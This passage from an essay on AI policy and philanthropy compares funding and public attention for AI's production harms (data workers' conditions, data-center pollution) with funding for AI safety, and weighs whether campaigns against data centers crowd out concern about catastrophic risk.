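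Several established organizations work on the problem. UNI Global Union, an international union federation, runs the *Tech Workers Rising* campaign for content moderators and data labelers. The American union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity interviewed US workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Fairwork (2025) reassessed Sama and listed changes the company had made. The DAIR research institute and two German institutions support the Data Workers' Inquiry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data Workers in Their Own Voices*. Omidyar Network's *Introducing the initiatives supported by the Data Empowerment Fund* describes a project with the African Content Moderators Union to build a database of the foreign companies that outsource work to Kenya.

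But large grants for AI and society don't necessarily pay for this work. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists grants of $500,000 each to DAIR, TechEquity and the AI Now Institute, among others, and describes none of the grants as funding for data work.

Groups that workers run themselves have had even less funding. Arets's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* reports that a Kenyan association gained 800 members within a few months in 2025 while its founders paid for everything themselves. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes the association still signing up members at a large event in Nairobi in 2026. Irani's *Turkopticon* (2025) describes a website where people who do small tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk can review those who hire them. At its peak, 20,000 workers used it each month. Volunteers maintained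 it for a decade, and burnout among them was "endemic". Irani began raising money for worker organizing only in 2019.

If 20 groups each spent $500,000 a year on data workers' conditions, the total would be $10 million, about 0.5% of what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. Actual spending on those conditions could be several times higher or lower.

| Problem | Money per year | What is included |
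|---|---|---|
| Climate change, all investment | $2.06 trillion (2025) | Companies, governments and households |
| Climate change, donations | $11.7–18.4 billion (2024) | Foundations and individuals; mitigation only |
| AI safety, donations | $1.85 billion (expected, 2026) | Large funders, with some double counting |
| Labor rights in the US, donations | $175 million (average, 2014–2018) | Institutional funders |
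| Data workers' conditions | No total exists | Perhaps $10 million, on the assumption above |

The premise that others already address the harms of producing AI is therefore well supported for climate change but poorly supported for data work. Dedicated spending understates the help available to data workers, because courts, labor ministries and public hospitals also serve them. The Kenyan association, for example, is working with the Ministry of Labour to draft a code of conduct for employers. But Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* finds that opaque outsourcing and a lack of regulation limit workers' ability to organize, so these institutions may be of little use to them.

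### Why neglect matters, and when it misleads

Neglectedness is part of the three-factor formula because returns usually diminish. A charity that can afford only one therapist for data workers will send her the people in the worst condition. The tenth therapist it hires may see people who would have recovered without treatment.

Returns can also rise with size. The cost of electricity from solar panels fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, partly because governments paid for early panels when they were expensive and manufacturers learned to make them cheaply. A dollar spent on solar power now buys about ten times as much electricity. A donor who avoided solar power in 2010 because governments were already funding it would have missed the chance to speed this up. (Today the low price has a different implication for donors, since many solar farms will make a profit without their help.)

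Worker organizing may have rising returns too. An employer can ignore a union that represents 2% of its staff more easily than one that represents 60%, so the first members may achieve little until others join. Irani found that after ten years and thousands of reviews, Turkopticon hadn't led workers to organize against Amazon's policies on their own. A small budget may therefore mean that easy opportunities remain, or that the field is still too small to achieve much.

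The total also doesn't measure how well people spend the money. Abraham and colleagues report that nearly 95% of the money for cutting emissions goes to energy, transport and buildings, while industry, farming and waste get little despite their high potential for reductions. Effective altruists have debated a similar point about foreign aid, on which rich countries spend nearly $200 billion a year. Some say that a problem with this much funding can still contain highly neglected solutions, because much aid serves political goals and the best health programs may do around 100 times as much good per dollar as others. Critics answer that if "neglected" can mean "badly funded", the word depends on a subjective judgment about other people's spending and could apply to almost anything. The critics are right about the word, but donors don't need it, because an unfunded program that prevents a lot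 of harm per dollar is a good choice however much money others waste on the same problem.

### Where one problem ends and another begins

How neglected a problem looks depends on how broadly we define it. Climate change gets $2 trillion a year. Pollution from data centers gets much less, and pollution from one data center in Memphis may get only the time of a few lawyers and residents. The McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* lists $500,000 in 2026 for CarbonPlan, a climate research group, but that money will pay for several projects, only one of which is a study of how data centers affect electricity prices.

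Defenders of the exclusion argument can reply that any problem looks neglected if you define it narrowly enough. Suppose a government gives the same cash payment to everyone in a country of a billion people. A town of 1,000 has a millionth of the country's poverty and receives a millionth of the money, so it looks a million times as neglected if you compare only the money. The two differences cancel, so an extra dollar does as much good there as anywhere else.

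AI safety can be divided in the same way. Corrigibility research is about designing AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. Manifund reports that a fund for this research had awarded about $207,000 by November 2026. Comparing that sum with all climate spending could make corrigibility look ten million times as neglected as climate change, though other funders and AI companies support related work.

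Splitting a problem into narrower ones is informative only where money and harm are unevenly distributed. Data centers cause about 0.5% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from burning fuel, so a proportional share of climate investment would be around $10 billion. Abraham and colleagues attribute only $2 billion, or 0.1%, to information and communication technology in 2024. The real gap may be small or nonexistent, however, because a wind farm that powers a data center presumably counts as energy investment. The evidence of a shortfall is stronger for data workers. Even labor rights, the broad category that includes them, attracts modest donations, and hardly any of the grants are for data work.

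Deciding whose spending to include is also difficult for AI safety. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had operating expenses of $203 billion in 2022 and presumably wants to avoid a global catastrophe. Some effective altruists have suggested, partly to provoke, that all of that spending could count as AI safety, because programmers spend their careers trying to make software do what they want. Others reply that only a tiny fraction of Alphabet's staff work on keeping advanced AI under control.

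The $2 trillion for climate change includes electric cars that people bought for ordinary reasons. If those count, so should the money that AI companies spend on making their models reliable for customers. A consistent rule would count spending, whatever its motive, to the extent that it uses up opportunities a donor might otherwise fund. This rule would exclude most of Alphabet's budget but still count its safety teams. For a donor who wants to pay for climate lobbying, it would also exclude most car purchases. Comparing only donations comes closer to this rule, and by that measure climate change gets 6 to 10 times as much as AI safety, rather than about 1,100 times as much.

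### Whether AI safety is still neglected

In 2023, Jackson Wagner answered the forum question *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?* by saying he would expect AI safety to resemble, at least, the global campaigns against climate change or the US military-industrial complex. AI safety is still neglected by that standard. Funders expect to give it $1.85 billion in 2026, about as much as Anthropic earned in revenue every ten days during the third quarter.

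But AI safety is much less neglected than it was. Donations more than tripled in a year. If returns diminish logarithmically and nothing else changes, an extra dollar now does about a third as much good as it did in 2025. Greaves and MacAskill assumed in 2021 that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least 1%. The field now receives almost twice that in a year. With logarithmic returns, adding a billion dollars to a field that spends $100 million has more than five times the effect of adding it to one that spends $1.85 billion.

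More capable models may have increased the danger, and they give researchers better systems to study. Either change could offset some of the fall in neglectedness.

The shortage of people now seems more serious than the shortage of money. Staff numbers grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, far more slowly than donations did in 2026. Coefficient Giving says staff time is what most limits its work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post by one of its grantmakers, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. The post says that having one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year.

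Still more money may be coming. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that philanthropists could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. If a tenth of the lower figure went to AI safety, its funding would double again.

This weakens the premise that any money or staff time spent on production harms is taken from work on catastrophe. If a donor's next $1 million for AI safety would sit unspent for a year until someone could assess it, spending the money on data workers now takes little away from AI safety. The premise is stronger for staff, because an experienced researcher or grantmaker who leaves AI safety for labor rights would be hard to replace, though few labor organizers are likely to be choosing between the two.

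### Measured and unmeasured results

The IPCC's 2022 assessment found that measures costing up to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide could cut the world's greenhouse gas emissions by at least half of their 2019 level by 2030. More than half of those cuts would cost less than $20 per ton. At the EPA's middle estimate of $190 of damage per ton, a measure that costs $20 per ton prevents $9.50 of damage for each dollar spent.

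For labor, the Ethiopian trial measured how a $300 grant with training affected earnings, but there is much less evidence about protecting data workers. The cost of a raise is easy to calculate, but nobody knows the cost of preventing one case of a trauma disorder. UNI Global Union recommends strictly limiting the time people spend with harmful content, and using blurring and grayscale to make images less vivid. A company with several offices could introduce these measures in a random selection of them first, then compare workers' health between offices a year later.

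AI safety funders have no agreed measure of success, so they rely on judgment, and their judgments differ. In the comments on the post about grantmakers, one reader named five organizations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. The grantmaker replied that some groups could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Without a measure of how much risk each group removes, an outsider can't tell who is right. Funders sometimes disagree about whether a project would help at all. According to Manifund, the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds consults a panel of outside organizations on grants whose balance of good and bad effects is in dispute, and it asked the panel to review 30 to 35 proposed grants in 2026.

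Missing measurements don't make safety work a bad investment, and a donor who funded only what researchers had already measured would ignore most political campaigns, including those for data workers. They do mean that one of the three factors is a guess. The other two can be filled in roughly, again counting only people now alive:

- *Scale*: if 100,000 data workers lose 4,000 healthy years annually to trauma, and AI poses a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the expected loss from extinction is 320 million healthy years, or 80,000 times as much.
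- *Neglectedness*: if data workers' conditions get $10 million a year and AI safety gets $1.85 billion, data work is 185 times as neglected.

Dividing 80,000 by 185 gives about 430, so an extra dollar would do about 430 times as much good in AI safety as in data work if a 1% increase in spending solved the same share of both problems. With the superforecasters' typical estimate of a 0.4% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, or about 0.005% a year, it would do 22 times as much. The priority claim can hold even though data work is far more neglected than AI safety, but only if AI safety isn't also far less tractable.

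Suppose, optimistically, that data work is tractable enough for a 1% increase in spending, $100,000, to prevent 1% of the trauma. That would save 40 healthy years at $2,500 each. A 1% increase in AI safety spending, $18.5 million, would match that cost per healthy year if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 43 million. Many safety researchers would consider that very easy to achieve, though no experiment could detect a change so small.

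## Experiments and political campaigns: does one concern crowd out another?

Attention may be scarcer than money. A legislature can pass only so many laws about AI in a year, and most voters think about the subject only occasionally. A campaign against pollution from data centers could therefore draw attention away from AI safety even if it took none of the field's money or staff. The exclusion argument depends on this happening. But researchers have mostly tested the opposite claim, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing.

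### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

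Participants then rated AI's dangers and benefits. In the first experiment (3,000 Americans, February 2024), they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In the second (1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, May 2024), they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third (4,800 Americans, June 2024) used the same three questions. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

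| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
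| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there is little sign that they made people care less about immediate harms. The only worrying result was a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The drop didn't reappear in the third experiment, which had a larger sample and asked each participant to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The third experiment's unadjusted p-values suggest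 that any fall was no more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded cautiously that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

This is good evidence against one form of the distraction complaint, but it doesn't test whether production harms draw attention away from catastrophe, which is a necessary premise of the exclusion argument. The immediate harms that most worried these participants included bias, misinformation and job losses, none of which is a production harm. The main results also come from separate ratings, which let participants rate every danger highly, although the first two experiments included a ranking task as well. And people who stay worried about two dangers may still have time to write to their senator about only one.

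A better test would be to show some people stories about data workers or polluting turbines, and then ask everyone to divide a fixed budget among AI's problems. Researchers could start with Hoes and Gilardi's published data, because one group in their experiment read only about immediate harms.

Until someone does this, people on both sides should be careful about assuming that attention is a fixed quantity. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites the experiments and says we should generally presume that claims of distraction are false. If that's right, a safety researcher who tells AI ethicists that fear of extinction doesn't distract from bias can't simply assume that concern about data centers distracts from extinction.

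### The distraction argument and institutions

Critics of existential-risk talk are often more worried about governments and companies than about newspaper readers. A 2023 editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses, urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn complaints of this kind into an argument with two premises. According to the first, talk of existential risk has four effects:

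- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion toward the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The second premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI rose about eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than warnings about extinction do. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, usually while playing down the risks of their products. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. The second premise fails if rules for present systems also reduce future risks, or if worry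 about one danger makes people pay more attention to others.

They do accept that one concern can distract from the other to some extent. Someone mainly worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data first, while someone worried about an AI takeover might think this would do nothing to prevent one. A regulator with time for only one rule would have to choose. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published one of the 2023 open letters on extreme risks, so critics may want to check the reasoning themselves. Most of it is easy to check because it relies on public events.

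Some of their evidence comes from an analysis of attention data in late 2023, a few months after extinction became front-page news. It used a simple statistical model to separate interest in existential risk from interest in AI generally. When Google searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches about copyright fell by about the same amount. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Critics such as Meredith Whittaker and Emily Bender gained Twitter followers faster than before. Funding also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years.

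These figures count against the claim that fear of extinction had largely crowded out other work by the end of 2023. They don't rule out a smaller effect, because ChatGPT was drawing attention to everything about AI, and these groups might have gained even more if nobody had mentioned extinction. The analyst worked in AI governance and was closer to the existential-risk camp. The search topics included neither data work nor the environment, so the figures are weak evidence about production harms in particular.

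Trade-offs are easiest to see where an institution has a fixed amount of space. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The International AI Safety Report dropped the environment and bias as topics when it narrowed its scope in 2026. In both cases, present harms lost space to more extreme ones. AlgorithmWatch makes a similar point about money, noting that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had directed $336 million to AI safety research. That figure alone doesn't show crowding out, because Open Philanthropy's donors might never have spent the money on data workers.

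### What Americans voted on in November 2026

The United States in 2026 is a good place to look for evidence that attention to production harms crowds out concern about catastrophe. In August, a survey by the news site Heatmap found that 75% of Americans would oppose a data center where they live (Merchant, 2026, *With the backlash to data centers, Flock and AI glasses*). In the November elections, voters went against data centers in 46 of 47 local referendums by one count (Huq, 2026, *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local*), though other counts differ slightly. *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that at least 17 of the measures were outright bans on large data centers, and cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called data centers a major or crucial factor in their choice.

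Few issues in AI policy have moved so many people to act. But the votes are weak evidence of what those people think about catastrophic risk. A resident can vote against a building because of its noise or her electricity bill and have no opinion about superintelligence. Masley points out that when Heatmap let people explain their opposition in their own words, very few mentioned an AI safety concern. Local measures are probably also most common where opposition is already strong, so a near-perfect record in 47 places doesn't mean the whole country would vote the same way.

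The results also do not show broad concern about production harms. None of these measures was about data workers, and a labeler in Nairobi cannot vote in an Ohio town. Data centers may even have drawn attention away from data work.

### Masley's case against joining the backlash

In a 2026 essay, Masley, who is known for comparing AI's footprint with that of everyday activities, advises safety advocates against welcoming a movement just because it makes life harder for AI companies. He is worried about advanced AI himself, and says people often ask why he doesn't go along with the backlash for the sake of safety. He thinks the backlash's effect on safety is "neutral to somewhat negative", though he calls himself deeply unsure.

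His first objection is that repeating false statistics about water would damage trust in AI safety. People in the field already ask the public to believe that machines might take control of the world or kill everyone, and a listener who finds out that their water statistics are false has good reason to doubt everything else they say. False claims may also attract supporters who don't much care whether claims are true, which would hurt a field that depends on careful judgment. His example is a headline that led readers to think a data center's everyday water use had dried up people's taps, when the story was about its construction.

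This objection is sound against false statistics, but it doesn't apply to accurate claims, such as the number of turbines that xAI ran in Memphis without a permit. Masley himself says that, to his knowledge, no AI safety group uses false statistics, so he is warning about what might happen. Even in his own example, if construction did dry up the taps, the residents suffered a production harm, and correcting the claim changes only what the builder should have done differently. A safety movement can also lose the trust of people who live beside a polluting site if it only ever tells them that the statistics are exaggerated.

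Masley also worries that the backlash leads people to underestimate AI. It's hard to believe both that a chatbot wastes enormous resources on nothing and that its successors could be dangerously powerful. Someone who refuses to use AI for environmental reasons also won't notice how quickly it is improving, which he considers the easiest argument for taking the risks seriously. This is plausible, but his evidence comes mainly from his own conversations. A survey could test whether people who overestimate AI's footprint also underestimate its abilities, and whether correcting the first belief changes the second.

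His political objection comes closest to the premise that concern about production harms crowds out concern about catastrophe. He fears that if one candidate wants to regulate the most powerful models and another wants to ban data centers, voters will see the second as tougher on AI. A politician who has supported a moratorium, a temporary ban on new data centers, can then claim to have dealt with the problem, and anyone proposing rules for AI models will have to explain why the state needs another AI bill.

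In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) raise a related worry from a different political starting point. They applaud communities for debating data centers but think the focus on buildings obscures the growing power of AI companies. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* adds that a pause is useful only if officials use it to gather data, demand transparency and bring legislators, companies and residents together.

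Senator Bernie Sanders is a counterexample to crowding out, at least so far. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data center construction nationwide until Congress passes further legislation. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, they presented it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". Months later, in September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI research until the country has a strict safety regime. Sanders evidently remained interested in regulating AI itself after proposing the moratorium. But we can't infer how the average state legislator will behave from one senator with long-standing views about technology companies. In response to this objection, Masley says that he really doesn't know, and that the public might get both kinds of law.

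Researchers could test for crowding out by comparing legislators who supported a moratorium with similar ones who didn't, and checking which group was more likely to vote later for rules on AI models. Supporters might already have been more hostile to AI companies, so it would be best to compare each legislator's votes before and after the moratorium was proposed.

### How much a state ban would slow AI

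In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on very large data centers (Sataua, 2026, *‘New York will lead the way’*). The moratorium lasts a year and, according to Brookings, pauses state environmental permits for sites that use at least 50 megawatts.

Masley doubts that such bans slow AI much, because companies can build elsewhere. America has plenty of empty land, and counties compete for the projects that others turn away. He adds that companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and he knows of no ban that has affected one yet. Most of the other data centers run models for customers. Restricting those would make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users without slowing the training he worries about.

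He supports this with an estimate, which he attributes to the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The essay gives no calculation. He says only that the figure assumes none of the blocked data centers would be built elsewhere, so the real delay would be shorter.

Epoch AI estimates that quarterly chip sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year. If the world's AI computing power grows at the same rate, it increases by about 0.01% an hour. The estimated delay of 5 to 10 hours therefore means that the ban leaves the world with roughly 0.05% to 0.1% less computing power than it would otherwise have had. A reduction that small is believable for a state where companies planned to build very little.

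The 10-hour figure would be too low for a state that companies depend on. Suppose a state would have hosted 5% of all the AI computing power that the world added in a year. At this growth rate, about 60% of the total is less than a year old, so the ban would remove about 3% of it, and the industry would need about 12 days to catch up. If better algorithms contribute as much to progress as computing power does, the delay would be about six days. Neither delay would give safety researchers much extra time, and both estimates assume that companies build none of the banned capacity elsewhere.

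The same arithmetic explains why Masley makes an exception for a national moratorium combined with strict export controls to keep China from catching up. If a country would have hosted half of the year's new computing power and none of it moved abroad, a one-year ban would set the industry back by almost five months. He thinks this might be good policy but isn't sure.

Like Masley, Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America’s Data Centers*, expects the elections to send investment from some states to others. Jamison also expects developers to end up in worse locations and wait longer for electricity, which would make AI more expensive. Companies pay for training partly with revenue from customers, so higher costs for running models could slow training indirectly, even if no ban applied to a training site.

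This effect will be hard to measure. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) notes that AI stocks were already falling before the election because investors doubted that revenue would cover the industry's spending. In October the research firm Gartner estimated that companies would spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it over the same period. If construction slows in 2028, voters may get credit or blame for a slowdown that investors would have caused anyway.

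Relocation is a problem for production harms as well, because a company that one town turns away may pollute a poorer one instead. Strict pollution limits that apply everywhere would prevent this. They also don't depend on false statistics, so most of Masley's objections don't apply to them. His essay is therefore a better argument against local moratoria than against working on production harms.

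It is even less relevant to data work. Politicians are unlikely to win elections by promising therapy for content labelers in Kenya, so there is little risk that they will use the issue to avoid regulating AI models.

### Whether AI safety can afford a second cause

Even an accurate and well-designed campaign might reduce support for AI safety somewhat. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay from July 2026, describes a hypothetical astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and raises money to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be right, but people will wonder how serious the asteroid threat can be if she has time to post about zoning.

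The essay distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, which AI safety can't avoid, from "hobby" politics, which it can. Rules for computing power, licenses for developers and international treaties are load-bearing. Hobby politics includes subjects like housing, immigration, feminism and the Middle East. Each opinion on one of these may put off someone who would otherwise have supported AI safety, and the whole movement loses that support. According to the essay, climate change became a left-wing issue in the United States, even though it threatens everyone, partly because fossil-fuel companies worked to make it one and partly because activists took positions on many other causes. To avoid the same outcome, the essay recommends that safety organizations stay nonpartisan, that their public figures keep their views on other causes to themselves, and that they seek allies in both parties.

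The essay doesn't discuss data workers or pollution from AI, so applying it to production harms is an inference. That inference is weaker than it may look, because production harms come from the same companies, and often the same buildings, as the systems that safety researchers fear, whereas zoning has nothing to do with asteroids. A closer analogy would be an astronomer whose deflection rocket is poisoning the people who build it. Reporters would ask her about the poisoning, and declining to answer because she works only on asteroids wouldn't help her credibility.

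Some production harms may also meet the essay's definition of load-bearing. A rule about where companies can build large data centers, or how much electricity those centers may use, is close to a rule about computing power. Data workers' pay is further from what AI safety needs, and an advocate who campaigned on it might well seem to have a second cause.

The risk of becoming partisan also differs between the two. Schneier and Sanders observe that opposition to data centers doesn't follow party lines, and Huq calls the November votes bipartisan. AI safety would probably lose few conservative supporters by backing limits on a data center's exhaust fumes. It might lose more by joining a campaign for unions, because left and right have long disagreed about them.

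One reader of the essay objected that avoiding the left had already done harm, because people who cared about safety but lacked the left's suspicion of profit went to work for AI companies and helped them race ahead. The author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam and so is a poor ally for people who think AI will transform the world. The author added that Republicans would hold the presidency until at least 2028 whatever happened in the midterms. The Democrats' victory in November strengthens the case for working with the left, but a bill still needs a Republican president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

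### Accepting imperfect remedies

If AI might kill everyone, it can seem odd for safety advocates to be particular about their allies. Jeff Hauser runs the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinizes the executive branch. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026), he says that people in a crisis accept solutions to the main problem almost regardless of the side effects. Cancer patients accept chemotherapy although they lose hair, muscle and white blood cells. The Russians burned their own food supplies in 1812 to starve Napoleon's army. By the same reasoning, people who fear extinction should be willing to give up some of their preferred policies.

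Some people in AI safety agree. Grace (2026) says in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. She adds that badly designed rules will very often just slow AI down by accident, which she doesn't consider a serious problem. She also thinks involving the public is less dangerous than some of her colleagues believe.

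Hauser's comparison depends on whether the remedy works. Patients put up with chemotherapy because it kills cancer cells, and nobody would accept the same side effects from a drug that didn't. Masley objects that state moratoria don't work because companies can keep training dangerous models somewhere else. He and Hauser could agree completely about how much to sacrifice and still disagree about moratoria, because the dispute is about how much a ban in one state slows the training of advanced models. If it slows training by only a few hours, the sacrifice achieves almost nothing. If higher costs and uncertainty slow the whole industry by months, Hauser and Grace have a strong case.

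A safety group can also accept an imperfect remedy without accepting false claims. It could support a moratorium because that would slow AI, say so openly, and decline to repeat statistics about water that it knows are wrong. Masley favors something like this. He says the backlash leaves room to build relationships with people who oppose data centers, as long as safety advocates treat them as intelligent friends and are honest about where they disagree.

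Several writers on the left want to combine the two concerns. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips writes that the left organizes against data centers and highlights the "appalling labor conditions" of data workers, but often dismisses talk of extinction as hype that helps the industry sell its products. He thinks the industry's record of exaggeration makes this suspicion reasonable, but he points out that the wolf does eventually come in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. He wants unions and government regulation to address the dangers of AI together.

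Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) treats a moratorium as leverage, because communities that can block construction can demand a say over AI in return for allowing it. This partly answers the point about relocation, but only if enough places act together, since a company can ignore one county's demands much more easily than those of 30 states.

Schneier (2026) likewise argues in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* that opposing data centers should be "just a starting point". He proposes taxing AI computation so that companies bear more of its environmental cost and the public shares in the profits. A high enough tax might also slow the training of the largest models, which some safety advocates want for their own reasons. Schneier calls the concentration of power in technology companies the greatest existential risk facing society today. That is a different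 concern from extinction, and the two might lead to different priorities once the coalition had won something.

Safety advocates would have to give up some control in such a coalition. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that they should, because the field has long worked through technical essays and private meetings, and public anger now has momentum that the field lacks. But most of the new supporters would care more about their electricity bills than about superintelligence, and might stop campaigning once a local project was canceled.

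Some policies would give both groups what they want even if neither changes its mind. Masley notes that training the most advanced models currently requires a few enormous sites that give off a lot of heat, so governments can more easily locate the training. He worries that a backlash could scatter the work among smaller buildings that are harder to find. If the law required every large data center to report its power supply, energy use and emissions, residents would know what was being released into their air, and regulators could more easily find the sites where companies could be training dangerous models.
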